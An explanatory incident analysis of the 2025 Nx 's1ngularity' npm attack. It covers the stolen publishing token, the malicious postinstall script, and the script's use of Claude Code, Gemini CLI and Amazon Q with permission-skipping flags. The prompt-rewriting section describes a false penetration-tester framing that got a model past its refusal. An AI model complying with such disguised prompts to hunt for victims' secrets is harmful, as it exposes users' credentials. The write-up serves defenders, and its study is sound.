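# The Nx "s1ngularity" npm attack and its use of AI coding tools to search for secrets

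## How attackers gained the power to publish Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, attackers published 19 malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a widely used build system for JavaScript software. A script in the packages collected credentials from the machines of people who installed them, tried to use AI coding tools on those machines to help with the search, and posted the results on the code-hosting site GitHub, in public repositories named "s1ngularity-repository". Over the following days, attackers used stolen credentials to make thousands of private repositories public.

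### Nx, npm and GitHub Actions

Nx is a build system, a tool that turns source code into a runnable program and usually tests it along the way. It serves large codebases in which many projects share one repository. When a developer makes a change, Nx works out which projects it affects and rebuilds only those. According to Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025), 2.5 million developers use Nx every day.

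Estimates of Nx's weekly downloads vary. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, put the main package, nx, at 4 million a week, and Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, put it at more than 4.6 million. McCarty, in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, counted 5.7 million, and more than 16 million for all eight packages that the attackers poisoned. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own post-mortem, gave about 6 million installs. None of the four explains how or when they counted. Download counts also don't show how many people use Nx, because one project often pulls in several Nx packages and automated build machines download them repeatedly. Kurmi, Gooding and McCarty write for companies that sell protection against this kind of attack.

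Developers get Nx from npm, which is both the public registry of JavaScript packages and the tool that installs them. An npm package can include a postinstall script, which runs automatically after the package is installed. Ordinary packages use these scripts for setup. The script has the same access to files as the person who started the installation, and it normally runs without a consent prompt.

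To release a new version, a maintainer or an automated job uses a publishing token, a secret string that npm accepts as proof of permission to publish. Anyone who has a copy of the token can publish too. Nx required its maintainers to use a second factor, such as a code from a phone, to log in to their accounts, but publishing with the token didn't require one.

Nx stored its npm publishing token on GitHub, where it also keeps its source code, because it ran its releases through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. As Datadog Security Labs explains, a project describes these jobs in files called workflows, and GitHub runs the relevant ones when something happens in the repository. For example, a workflow can run when someone submits a pull request, which is a proposed change. Anyone can submit one to an open-source project. GitHub gives each running job a temporary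 token for working on the repository, and the job can also use secrets the project has stored, such as an npm publishing token.

The malware also used AI coding CLIs, which were already installed on many victims' machines. These are command-line programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, in which a language model reads files and runs commands for the user. They can access whatever the user can. They normally ask before taking consequential steps, but each of the three has a start-up option, here called a permission-skipping flag, that turns off these prompts. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) lists the flags that the attackers' script used.

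### From a pull request title to the npm token

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces in full Nx's own security advisory, the fullest account of the break-in. Nx reconstructed the theft from GitHub's audit logs. The pull request that started the theft no longer exists and Nx could not recover it, so Nx had to infer parts of the account, which it labels as inference.

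The attack started from an injection flaw that Nx's team introduced on 21 August, at 20:31 UTC, when it merged pull request 32458. The pull request added a workflow to check that the titles of incoming pull requests followed the project's format. The workflow copied each title into a shell command. GitHub inserted the title before the shell read the command, so the shell would run any commands in the title as if they were part of the workflow's own code.

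An AI tool seems to have helped write the workflow. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, quotes the line "Generated with Claude Code", and a developer's blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, points to the same line in the pull request. Snyk writes more cautiously that the contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". The line is evidence that somebody used the tool, but it doesn't show how much of the file the tool wrote. Nx's advisory and post-mortem don't mention AI authorship. In any case, people at Nx merged the file, and GitHub's documentation warns about the feature that made it dangerous.

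That feature is pull_request_target, a trigger that tells GitHub when to start a workflow. With the ordinary trigger, pull_request, GitHub treats a job started by an outsider's proposal as untrusted and restricts what it can do. With pull_request_target, GitHub runs the job as part of the project that receives the proposal, with that project's permissions. For Nx, this meant a token that could read from and write to the repository.

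The attacker used the flaw on 24 August. At 20:50 UTC a commit appeared that changed Nx's publishing workflow so that it would send the npm token to an outside address. At 21:04 a pull request arrived with commands in its title. GitHub started the title check, the shell ran the commands, and the attacker gained the job's read/write token. According to Nx's advisory, the team's best reading of the logs is that the attacker then used this token to start the publishing workflow, with the altered code, inside Nx's own repository. The workflow loaded the npm token as it would for any release, and the altered code sent it out. By 21:11 the record of the publishing run was gone. Strumpflohner writes that the attackers deleted branches and workflow runs to cover their tracks.

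The publishing workflow released nothing that day. Its only use to the attacker was that it held the token.

Nx had protected this workflow. Its publishing jobs ran only in repositories that Nx's organisation owned, and forks, the copies in which outsiders prepare their changes, could not access its secrets. Branch rules also prevented the stolen GitHub token from writing directly to master, the main line of the code. But the run started inside the right repository, so it passed the ownership check, and it could use a branch other than master. veganmosfet (2025) adds in *The nx Supply Chain Attack* that a token of this kind cannot edit workflow files. It can still edit the scripts that a workflow calls, which fits Strumpflohner's account of a malicious script replacing a legitimate one.

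Strumpflohner names three conditions that had to hold together.

- **The title check had an injection flaw and ran under pull_request_target.** Without the flaw, a hostile title would have stayed a piece of text. Under the ordinary trigger the commands would still have run, but in a job without the project's permissions.
- **The repository gave its workflows read and write access by default.** GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories in February 2023 and left existing ones, including Nx's, as they were. With a read-only token the attacker could have run commands on a temporary machine but could not have added a branch or started another workflow. One line in the title check limiting its permissions would have had the same effect.
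- **People could start the publishing workflow by hand.** Nx used this option, workflow_dispatch, to make test releases from pull requests. It also lets a program start the workflow through GitHub's interface for software, on whichever branch the program names. The workflow's other triggers were a schedule, which used the protected master branch, and the publication of an official release.

Houwing also points out that Nx stored the npm token as a repository secret, which every workflow on every branch can use. GitHub can instead limit a secret to chosen branches or require a named person to approve each use, and either restriction could have stopped the theft at its last step. Strumpflohner makes the broader point that anyone who got into the repository could publish to npm, and calls this Nx's one critical mistake.

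### Why the fix of 22 August failed

Nx had warning of the flaw two and a half days before the theft. At 02:48 UTC on 22 August, about six hours after the merge, the security researcher Adnan Khan posted on X that the new workflow contained an injection flaw. Nx's team noticed the post at 19:17 UTC and removed the workflow from the master branch 28 minutes later. The team then turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, which found no critical vulnerabilities.

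The team considered the matter closed, partly because the title check had no access to secrets. It later wrote in the advisory that it had not fully understood how running commands in the check could expose one. The team had missed that the check could start a different workflow that had access to a secret.

The fix also left most of the exposure in place because it removed the flawed workflow only from master. The sender of a pull request chooses which branch it proposes to change, and under pull_request_target GitHub runs the version of the workflow stored on that branch. The flawed file had been on master for about 23 hours, and any branch that picked it up in that time kept its copy after the team cleaned master. An attacker could still run it by opening a pull request against one of those branches. Nx believes this is what happened, and its team reproduced the attack by the same route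 on 27 August. Working independently, veganmosfet got the same result in a practice repository with two branches after removing the flawed workflow only from the main one, but cautioned that the real attack may have differed in detail.

Copies of the flawed workflow were hard to find, even when Nx was looking for them. On 27 August, the team updated all the outdated branches it had identified. GitHub Security Lab (2025), which looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, later found the workflow on two more branches, one for the 21.4 release series and one for the website. By then, Nx required two-factor authentication to publish packages, which limited what an attacker could have done with those branches.

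Khan's post led to an argument about disclosing the flaw publicly. Gooding notes that researchers often publicize flaws in public code and that the pressure works, as Nx acted within a day. But Gooding also argues that the post "effectively gave attackers a head start" by explaining how the bug could lead to the npm token. The timing is compatible with that, since the malicious commit came 66 hours after the post, but Gooding offers no evidence that the attacker had read it. The workflow was in a public repository, where anyone searching for this well-known combination of trigger and flaw could have found it, and Nx's removal of the file was also public.

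A private report would have been more cautious. Nx had an email address for such reports, but it added a security policy pointing researchers to the address only after the attack. It isn't clear that a private report would have changed Nx's response much. The public post connected the title check to the npm token, but the team missed that connection, and McCarty concludes that the developers "didn't understand the threat". If they had misunderstood a private email in the same way, they would have made the same partial fix, and fewer people would have known what remained vulnerable.

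### The releases of 26 August

The attackers held the npm token for two days before using it to publish to npm without going through Nx's repository. The times below come from Nx's advisory, converted from US Eastern time to UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | Version 21.5.0 of nx, @nx/eslint, @nx/node, @nx/js, @nx/workspace and @nx/devkit; version 3.2.0 of @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud |
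| 22:39 | Version 20.9.0 of nx, @nx/devkit, @nx/js, @nx/workspace and @nx/node |
| 23:54 | nx 20.10.0 and 21.6.0 |
| 27 August, 00:16 | nx 20.11.0 |
| 00:17 | nx 21.7.0 |
| 00:30 | A user reports the malware on Nx's GitHub page |
| 00:37 | nx 21.8.0 and 20.12.0 |
| 01:54 | A user reports the malware to npm |
| 01:58 | A member of Nx's team sees the GitHub report |
| 02:44 | npm removes the malicious versions of nx and five other packages |
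| 10:20 | npm removes @nx/key 3.2.0 and @nx/enterprise-cloud 3.2.0 |

The attackers published eight malicious versions of nx and eleven malicious versions across the other seven packages. SafeDep's *nx Build System Compromised Targeting Linux and MacOS developers* gives the same totals. Accounts that report eight malicious versions, including Kurmi's, count only nx. The advisory is inconsistent about when version 20.9.0 of the four supporting packages was published. Its timeline gives 22:39, but its list of affected versions gives 00:42.

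The attackers published malicious versions in both the 20 and 21 series of Nx, so projects that had stayed on the older series could also install them. Recent genuine versions came with provenance, a signed record of a package's source code and build process. The malicious versions had none, which is how the Nx team later knew that they had not come from its own release process. This difference did not protect users at the time, because npm installs packages with or without provenance.

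The malicious versions of nx were available for 4 hours and 12 minutes, counting from the first release. Two smaller packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed up for 11 hours and 48 minutes. Kurmi and Snyk say the main attack lasted about 5 hours and 20 minutes. Kurmi's timeline shows that this figure runs until 03:52 UTC, when Nx's organisation owner revoked the compromised account's access, rather than 02:44, when npm took the packages down. For nearly an hour and a half of the four hours, the first user's report had been posted but nobody at Nx had seen it.

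### Infection through the Nx Console extension

Some people who found a "s1ngularity-repository" in their GitHub accounts had no project that used Nx. A package can reach a machine without the machine's owner asking for it, for instance because another package depends on it or because an AI agent installs it during a task. In this attack, an unusual route was Nx Console, an extension that adds Nx's features to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and to editors built on it, such as Cursor. Nx Console had over 2.2 million installations in May 2026, according to StepSecurity (2026).

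When a developer opened the editor, the extension checked for the newest version of Nx by having npm's tools install the latest nx package and report its version number. Installing the package ran its postinstall script. According to Kurmi, Nx had introduced the check in one change to the extension and in another added the "-y" option, which approves the installation without asking the developer. The newest version of nx was malicious from 22:37 UTC on 26 August until 02:44 the next morning. Opening the editor in those hours could be enough to infect a Mac or Linux machine (the script exited immediately on Windows).

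Sources disagree about which versions of the extension did this. Nx's advisory gives 18.6.30 to 18.65.1, and Gooding and Semgrep repeat that range. Kurmi gives 18.63.x to 18.65.x and is the only one to cite a reason, a GitHub comment that traces the behaviour to the two changes. The advisory's 18.6.30 may be a typo for 18.63.0, which would explain the difference, but the wider range is still safer for checking an old machine.

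Nx learned of this route from users' reports at about 07:33 UTC on 27 August, almost five hours after npm had removed the malicious versions of nx. It released a version of the extension without the check that same day. Nobody had tampered with the extension itself in this attack. Hsu's *Postmortem* recounts a separate attack in May 2026, in which an attacker with a contributor's stolen GitHub credentials published a malicious version of Nx Console, 18.95.0.

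## How the malware used Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and how well it worked

The postinstall script in the malicious packages was called telemetry.js. Google's security teams call the malware QUIETVAULT. The attackers did not disguise the code, and Kurmi reprints one version in full, so readers can tell what the AI tools did from what ordinary code did.

### What telemetry.js did

The script first copied the machine's environment variables into a record for later upload. These variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep passwords and API keys in them. On Windows the script then stopped without sending anything. On macOS and Linux it checked for the commands that start Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and recorded which ones it found.

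The script then ran each of those tools in turn with the same prompt, which told the tool to search the disk for certain kinds of files and write their locations to a new file, /tmp/inventory.txt. Each tool had 200 seconds, so this step could take up to ten minutes on a machine with all three. The script added the tools' output to its record, so the leaked data included their replies, and researchers could later read the refusals.

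After this, telemetry.js took the GitHub and npm credentials using ordinary code. It ran GitHub's command-line program, which prints the user's token on request. If the user was logged in to npm, it also copied .npmrc, the settings file where npm keeps its login token. It then added a shutdown command to the start-up files of the bash and zsh shells, so that each new terminal window would try to turn the machine off.

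Last, the script read every file listed in /tmp/inventory.txt. It didn't check whether a file contained a secret, and it set no limit on the number or size of files. It kept the contents but not the file names. If it had found a GitHub token, it uploaded the whole record to a public repository.

The AI tools therefore only had to list file locations, which let the attackers write prompts that looked harmless. In three of their four prompts, they told the tool not to open files, or to open them only to confirm that they were plain text. Even if a model followed that instruction exactly, telemetry.js would still copy the files a few minutes later.

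Running the AI tools first was risky for the attackers. npm waits for a postinstall script to finish, so some developers would have seen their installation hang for minutes. Anyone who cancelled the installation during that time would probably have stopped the script before it took a token or uploaded anything.

### The permission-skipping flags

The script started Claude Code with the flag --dangerously-skip-permissions, Gemini CLI with --yolo and Amazon Q with --trust-all-tools. All three flags are documented, and Deepwatch's *NX Breach* notes that Anthropic's documentation advises using the Claude Code flag "with caution".

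Even with the flags, the model can refuse a request, and the tool may still limit which folders it can use. Both obstacles hindered the malware. On some machines, Claude Code's flag also failed because the tool required the user to approve its use.

### How the prompt changed

The attackers rewrote the prompt several times in about two hours. In the first version, they named the folders to search, limited the search depth, and listed file names associated with cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and stored passwords. In the second, they told the model that it was an authorised penetration tester, someone hired by a system's owner to attack it. They also removed the mention of wallets and asked for ordinary text files, including logs, settings and README files.

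A third version of the prompt dropped the penetration-testing story and gave the model the role of a file-search agent. The fourth kept that role, specified that the machine ran Linux, excluded source code from the search, and emphasized configuration files.

The cloud-security company Wiz, which collected much of the leaked data, describes three of these four prompts in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, omitting the general file search. McCarty examined 11 of the 19 malicious packages for *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* and found all four. Snyk also prints the general file-search prompt, so it almost certainly existed. Wiz and McCarty assign the prompts to versions of nx as follows.

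| Published (UTC) | Version of nx | Prompt according to Wiz | Prompt according to McCarty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:32 | 21.5.0 | Wallets | Wallets |
| 22:39 | 20.9.0 | Wallets | Not examined |
| 23:54 | 20.10.0 | Not listed | Penetration test |
| 23:54 | 21.6.0 | Penetration test | Not examined |
| 00:16 | 20.11.0 | Wallets | Not examined |
| 00:17 | 21.7.0 | Penetration test | General file search |
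| 00:37 | 21.8.0 and 20.12.0 | Linux file search | Linux file search |

They contradict each other only on 21.7.0. If Wiz is right about 20.11.0, the attackers went back to the wallet prompt after trying the penetration-testing one.

McCarty concludes that the attackers had planned little and were "essentially testing in real-time". The uploads were public and contained the tools' replies, so the attackers could have read the refusals and reworded the prompt in response, but no source shows that they did.

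The last prompt probably reached many of the victims, because version 21.8.0 was the newest release for 127 of the 252 minutes in which malicious versions of nx were available. But the prompt was poorly suited to most of their systems. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS rather than Linux.

### How often the tools produced a list

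Wiz and GitGuardian both used the leaked data to measure the results. That data excludes machines where the malware ran but found no GitHub token, because the malware uploaded nothing from them.

Wiz had data on more than 1,000 of the 1,700 or so users whose secrets leaked in the first wave. About half had at least one of the three AI tools. Most of these had Claude Code, while roughly 15% had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q. Many tools never processed the request because the user had run out of credit, wasn't logged in or had a faulty configuration.

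When Claude Code ran, the model refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because, by default, Gemini CLI works only within the folder where it starts.

Many searches by all three tools covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. This was probably because npm runs a postinstall script from inside the package's folder, so telemetry.js started the AI tools there. The first prompt included an instruction to look elsewhere, but the later prompts referred only to "the filesystem".

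Overall, Wiz reports that AI succeeded in exfiltrating data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian found AI tools on 33% of systems. It reports that a tool wrote the list on 95 of the 366 systems (26%) where the malware tried to use one, which looks almost the same as Wiz's figure.

The two rates are probably shares of different groups, however. Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases, which is under a quarter of its whole sample, including machines with no AI tool. If only half the machines had a tool, the success rate among those would be up to about 50%. GitGuardian's 26% covers only machines with a tool. Its figure of 95 is about 9% of its whole sample of 1,079 repositories.

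Part of the gap may come from how the companies chose their samples. GitGuardian counted repositories in which it detected at least one secret, and published its figures on 28 August, while the attack was still under way. Wiz counted users, some of whom had several repositories, and published after the activity had died down. Differences in how they detected AI tools are a less likely cause, because telemetry.js recorded which tools it found. Neither company explains its method well enough to establish the cause. Together, the figures suggest that the AI search produced something on roughly a tenth to a quarter of the machines that leaked data.

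Most of what the AI search produced was worthless. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in over 20,000 files, mostly keys for cloud platforms or for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That is less than 5% of the more than 2,000 verified secrets Wiz counted in the first wave. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, which the attackers had asked for first.

The true yield may have been somewhat higher, because a count of valid secrets can miss some valuable files. A company can test an API key by checking whether the service accepts it, but it can't easily test a private key without knowing which machine it gives access to.

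### McCarty's test on one Mac

McCarty ran the four prompts through Claude Code and Gemini CLI on one Mac, with the same permission-skipping flags the attackers used. The test did not include Amazon Q.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | Refused every time | Worked every time; listed 37,810 files |
| Penetration test | Listed 181,071 files | Searched only an empty folder at first; listed about 408,000 files when run again |
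| General file search | Worked in 2 of 10 runs; one successful run listed 587 files | Failed every time |
| Linux file search | Listed 89 files each time | Found nothing at first; created the list in 2 of 5 further runs, then reported that it couldn't write to it |

In the test, Claude refused to search for wallets and private keys, responding that such a search could be malicious. It then carried out a far broader search when the prompt described the work as authorised testing, which shows how much the wording could affect its response.

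McCarty's percentages are less reliable. The summary gives Claude a 50% success rate on the Linux prompt, but McCarty describes it finding 89 files every time. It gives Gemini 50% on the penetration-testing prompt, for which McCarty describes only two runs. McCarty also sometimes uses "guardrails" for two different obstacles, a model's refusals and a tool's folder limits. Claude refused the wallet prompt, while Gemini failed mainly because of its folder limits. McCarty also blames a folder limit for Claude's empty list in the general file search, but Claude reported only that it had found no matching files in the folders it could reach, so it may instead have searched badly.

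The large file counts are also weak evidence of how many secrets were stolen. McCarty describes the files as potentially containing credentials, but the second prompt asked for almost any text file. telemetry.js put everything it collected into one upload, and GitHub rejects very large files, so hundreds of thousands of documents could have blocked the upload and kept the tokens from leaking too. The cases that Wiz found averaged only about 80 files each, and some of the searches that found the most files may be missing from the leaked data because their uploads failed.

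Wiz's evidence on the penetration-testing prompt seems to point the other way. Wiz reports that the phrase "penetration testing" led models to refuse. Claude accepted that prompt a few times on McCarty's Mac, but this is weak evidence against Wiz's finding, because Wiz drew on far more machines and models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way. Wiz gives no refusal rate for each prompt, though, so its finding could mean that the new wording caused more refusals than the wallet prompt, or only that some models cited the phrase when they refused. Claude could have refused the penetration-testing prompt on many machines and still have refused the wallet prompt more often.

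### What the AI tools added

telemetry.js ran with the user's own access to the disk, so it could have searched for the same files itself. McCarty made this point in an earlier post, noting that the attackers could easily have included a system command to do the search. In the later test, that is more or less what Gemini did with the wallet prompt. It turned the prompt into a command for "find", a standard file-search program on macOS and Linux.

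The best argument for using AI is its flexibility. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes the attack as a step beyond simple scripts because it used the problem-solving abilities of tools that victims already had. In a small example from McCarty's test, Gemini's first "find" command failed because it used options that macOS doesn't support, so Gemini rewrote the command and tried again. A fixed command with the same mistake would have failed on most victims' machines. But the attackers could have avoided the problem by writing the search in JavaScript, which telemetry.js already used and which works the same way on macOS and Linux.

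The models could have added more by judging what was in the files. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes malware that uses a model's understanding of context to find secrets in source code and configuration files. The Nx attackers didn't ask the tools to do this. Their later prompts told the tools to leave the contents alone, probably to avoid refusals, so the models only matched file names.

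Wiz suggests that AI may also have helped the attackers avoid detection. Security software that looks for suspicious code may overlook a search request written in English, and the program that carries out the search is one the developer installed and trusts. Using the victim's own tools also meant the attackers didn't have to put an API key for an AI service in the malware, where investigators could have found it and cancelled it. But the rest of telemetry.js was easy to spot. When Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran a malicious version of Nx under its own monitoring product, the product flagged the calls to GitHub during installation, which didn't involve AI.

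Despite these possible benefits, the AI step usually failed and delayed the rest of the theft. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that attackers at this stage were using AI "just for the novelty of it" and would have done better without it. The results in this case support the second claim, but the attackers' motives remain unknown.

Google's publications differ on how much AI contributed. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, QUIETVAULT used a local AI tool to run prompts that "helped locate and steal GitHub and NPM tokens". The code does not support this, because telemetry.js took both tokens directly and none of the four prompts mentions GitHub or npm. An AI tool could have found another copy of a token in a settings file, but the malware did not need AI to steal the tokens.

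Two other Google reports are more accurate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) says the malware used AI to look for secrets in addition to the tokens. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a break-in that Mandiant investigated, probably the one behind the statement in *M-Trends*. In that account, the malware stole a developer's GitHub token and separately used the AI tool "to attempt" a search of the machine.

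### Whether this was the first attack of its kind

Kurmi calls the attack the "first known case" of malware using developers' AI command-line tools in this way, but elsewhere in the post calls it one of the first. Snyk also calls it "likely one of the first".

Malware that used language models already existed. The security company SentinelOne found a program called MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code giving an attacker remote control of a machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal relied on a service that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* calls it potentially the earliest known example of such malware. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

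Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, on 17 July 2025 and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The malware sent requests to an Alibaba model over the internet and ran the commands that came back. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

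Both programs contacted a model through an online service, whereas the Nx malware took over AI agents that victims had already installed. The closest precedent is an attack on Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code six weeks earlier. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q developer extension for VS Code compromised* reports that an outsider added code to the extension on 13 July 2025. The code was meant to start the Amazon Q command-line tool with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and with the flags --trust-all-tools and --no-interactive, which telemetry.js later used too. Amazon released the altered extension on 17 July and replaced it two days later.

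AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that a syntax error prevented the code from running. This finding comes from Amazon's own investigation, and BeyondMachines reports that some researchers doubted it. If Amazon is right, the Nx attack is the first known case of malware getting AI coding tools to run on victims' machines, though someone else had already tried the method.

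## How stolen data reached public GitHub repositories, and what followed

The malware's script, telemetry.js, used each victim's stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account. The repository was called "s1ngularity-repository", and some later versions of the malware added "-0" or "-1" to the name. The script then uploaded everything it had gathered as a single file, results.b64.

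The file was encoded in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 has no key, and a standard command on most computers decodes it. GitGuardian suggests that the attackers encoded the data to get past basic detection, since simple scanners look for the patterns of passwords and tokens. Sources disagree on whether the file had two layers of encoding or three. The code that Kurmi reprints encodes the data three times, but Kurmi's example decodes a published file in two steps. This is probably because GitHub's interface takes uploads in base64 and removes one layer when it stores them.

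### Why the attackers used their victims' accounts

The Nx attackers could collect the stolen data by searching GitHub for the repository name and downloading the files. They didn't need a server of their own, which malware often uses to receive stolen data but which investigators can trace or shut down. Wiz thinks they chose this method to limit their exposure. They had apparently stolen Nx's npm token through webhook.site, a service that displays whatever data someone sends to it, but its limit of 100 records for anonymous users was far too low for thousands of victims.

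The script could upload stolen data only if it had a GitHub token. It got the token from GitHub's command-line program, so it uploaded nothing from people who didn't have that program or weren't logged in to it. It also accepted only tokens with two particular prefixes, so it ignored GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which have a different prefix and which owners can restrict to chosen repositories.

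Nobody knows how many people ran the malware without losing data. SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that, according to Wiz, the number of infected users is "likely much higher" than the number with leaked secrets. Wiz itself said only that a broader pool of users "may have run the malware".

The second drawback for the attackers was that other criminals could read the data too. McCarty calls the public uploads "pretty noisy", and GitGuardian considers it a safe bet that the attackers, and possibly opportunists, downloaded everything before GitHub removed it. Public access also complicates the investigation, because someone who later used a stolen token may have had no part in the attack on Nx.

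### What leaked in the first wave

The uploads from infected machines, mostly on 27 August, were the first of three waves of leaks. Wiz counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. Many were developers whose own machines had run the malware, often through the Nx Console extension. Wiz's first post on the attack also mentions infections in automated build systems such as GitHub Actions.

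GitGuardian reported on 28 August that 1,346 repositories had the name the attackers chose. It found at least one secret in 1,079 of them. In total, it found 2,349 distinct secrets, most commonly for GitHub, npm, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and about half still worked.

Wiz counts more users than GitGuardian counts repositories, which is odd because every user in Wiz's total had at least one repository. GitGuardian counted early, and elsewhere in the same post it puts the total at "nearly 1,400" and "over 1,400", so timing may explain some of the gap. GitGuardian also found no secret in about 270 repositories, even though the script created a repository only when it had a GitHub token to upload. Failed uploads may be the reason. The script created the repository before uploading the file in a separate step, so an empty repository would remain if GitHub rejected the file.

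The counts of secrets are harder to compare because Wiz reports more than 2,000 "verified" secrets without defining the word. If it means secrets that still worked, Wiz found nearly twice as many as GitGuardian, which found just over 1,100 working secrets. If it means secrets that were genuine but might have expired, the two companies' counts roughly agree. Wiz says other reports match its own data, which favours the second reading.

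The most common type of working secret in GitGuardian's data was the "GitHub OAuth App Key". GitGuardian found this surprising and attributed it to an application that connects Nx's cloud service to GitHub. A simpler explanation may be that the malware stole tokens from GitHub's command-line program, which normally logs in with an OAuth token.

### GitHub hid the data three days before it cancelled the tokens

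According to Kurmi, GitHub made the repositories private and removed them from its search results at 09:05 UTC on 27 August. In its first post, Wiz said the data was exposed for around eight hours. The first malicious release came out ten and a half hours before the takedown, so the earliest uploads may have been public for longer.

GitGuardian continued to record new leaks until 15:36 that day, in a time zone it doesn't specify, and could still see ten public repositories at 16:50 Central European time. npm had removed most of the malicious versions by then, but machines that already had copies could still run them.

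Hiding a repository doesn't revoke the secrets in it, so anyone who had downloaded a results.b64 file could keep using them until their owner or the issuing service revoked them. Wiz checked how many of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked over the following days. Its results and the timings in its first post show how late the tokens were revoked.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 09:05 | GitHub hides the repositories |
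| 28 August, morning | Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still work |
| 28 August, about 16:00 | Attackers start making victims' private repositories public |
| 29 August, about 02:00 | This activity largely stops |
| 29 August, evening | Almost 80% of the tokens still work |
| Between the evenings of 29 and 30 August | GitHub revokes stolen tokens in bulk, after which roughly 5% still work |
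| 31 August, evening | Two compromised accounts start publishing another organisation's repositories |

About 31 hours passed between the takedown and the start of the second wave. GitHub could probably have prevented most of what followed by revoking the tokens when it hid the repositories. Wiz gives no reason for the delay.

Victims could have revoked their own tokens, but many didn't know they needed to. Strumpflohner writes that Nx's team warned the owners of leaked repositories by opening issues, which are public notes on a repository's page. But the repositories belonged to individual users, and Wiz found that the warnings weren't reaching the right people at the companies whose secrets had leaked. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack affected them.

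GitHub's takedown may have made this worse by removing the most visible sign of the theft. Nx warned in its advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, that GitHub might already have deleted the repository, and told users to check their account's security log instead. McCarty talked to several victims who had noticed changes to files on their machines, but none had disabled their GitHub or npm keys.

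The npm tokens stayed valid longer. When Wiz published its figures in early September, more than 40% of those from the first wave, almost 100 tokens, still worked. Any of them might have let a thief publish malicious versions of other packages.

### Private repositories made public

In the second wave, an attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public and rename them "s1ngularity-repository-" followed by five random letters. Wiz found that the attacker connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and used a simple Python script that handled one repository at a time. Kurmi reports that attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised personal accounts. An organisation that made its own repository private again could still have a copy exposed elsewhere.

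News reports give different totals because Wiz's counts rose as the attack went on. By 18:00 UTC on 28 August, Wiz had counted more than 190 affected users and organisations and over 3,000 repositories. By the next afternoon the figures were 400 and 5,500, and the final count was at least 480 accounts and over 6,700 repositories. About two-thirds of the accounts belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed.

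GitGuardian's total of 10,767 repositories is much higher than Wiz's. GitGuardian used GitHub's log of public events, which records each time someone makes a repository public. Wiz doesn't explain how it counted and gives its figures as minimums, so it may have missed repositories that GitHub or their owners quickly hid. GitGuardian may also have counted copies of repositories.

McCarty's account also differs from Wiz's on duration and ownership. McCarty writes that the wave lasted roughly 48 hours, compared with about ten hours in Wiz's first post, and that most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, though some belonged to companies and several universities. The longer period could include slower activity after the main burst. Wiz's ownership figure is stronger evidence because it comes from a count, while McCarty describes what stood out over three days of looking. The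 copies in personal accounts could also have made organisations' code look like individuals' work.

GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the exposed repositories, but did not specify whether it had removed duplicates. Of these, 11,168 still worked, about ten times as many as it found in the first wave. The share that worked was only 13%, compared with about half in the first wave, perhaps because repositories keep old versions of files that contain expired passwords. The attacker needed only GitHub tokens to expose these secrets, whereas the AI search had found fewer than 100 that worked.

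In a smaller third wave, which began on the evening of 31 August, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation, with "_bak" added to their names and "S1ngularity" as the description. This was after GitHub's mass revocation, so the attacker must have had tokens that survived it or another way into the accounts. "_bak" is a common label for backups, so the attacker may have been uploading copies made earlier.

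Many reports give totals of 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. The first number is in the headline of Toulas's *AI-powered malware hit 2,180 GitHub accounts in “s1ngularity” attack* (2025). Both totals match sums of Wiz's figures for different waves (1,700 users plus 480 accounts, and 6,700 repositories plus 500). The account total probably counts some people twice, because most personal accounts in the second wave would have belonged to people whose tokens had leaked in the first. The repository total leaves out the repositories the malware created, and using GitGuardian's count for the second wave would raise it to over 11,000.

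### How one company lost control of its cloud systems

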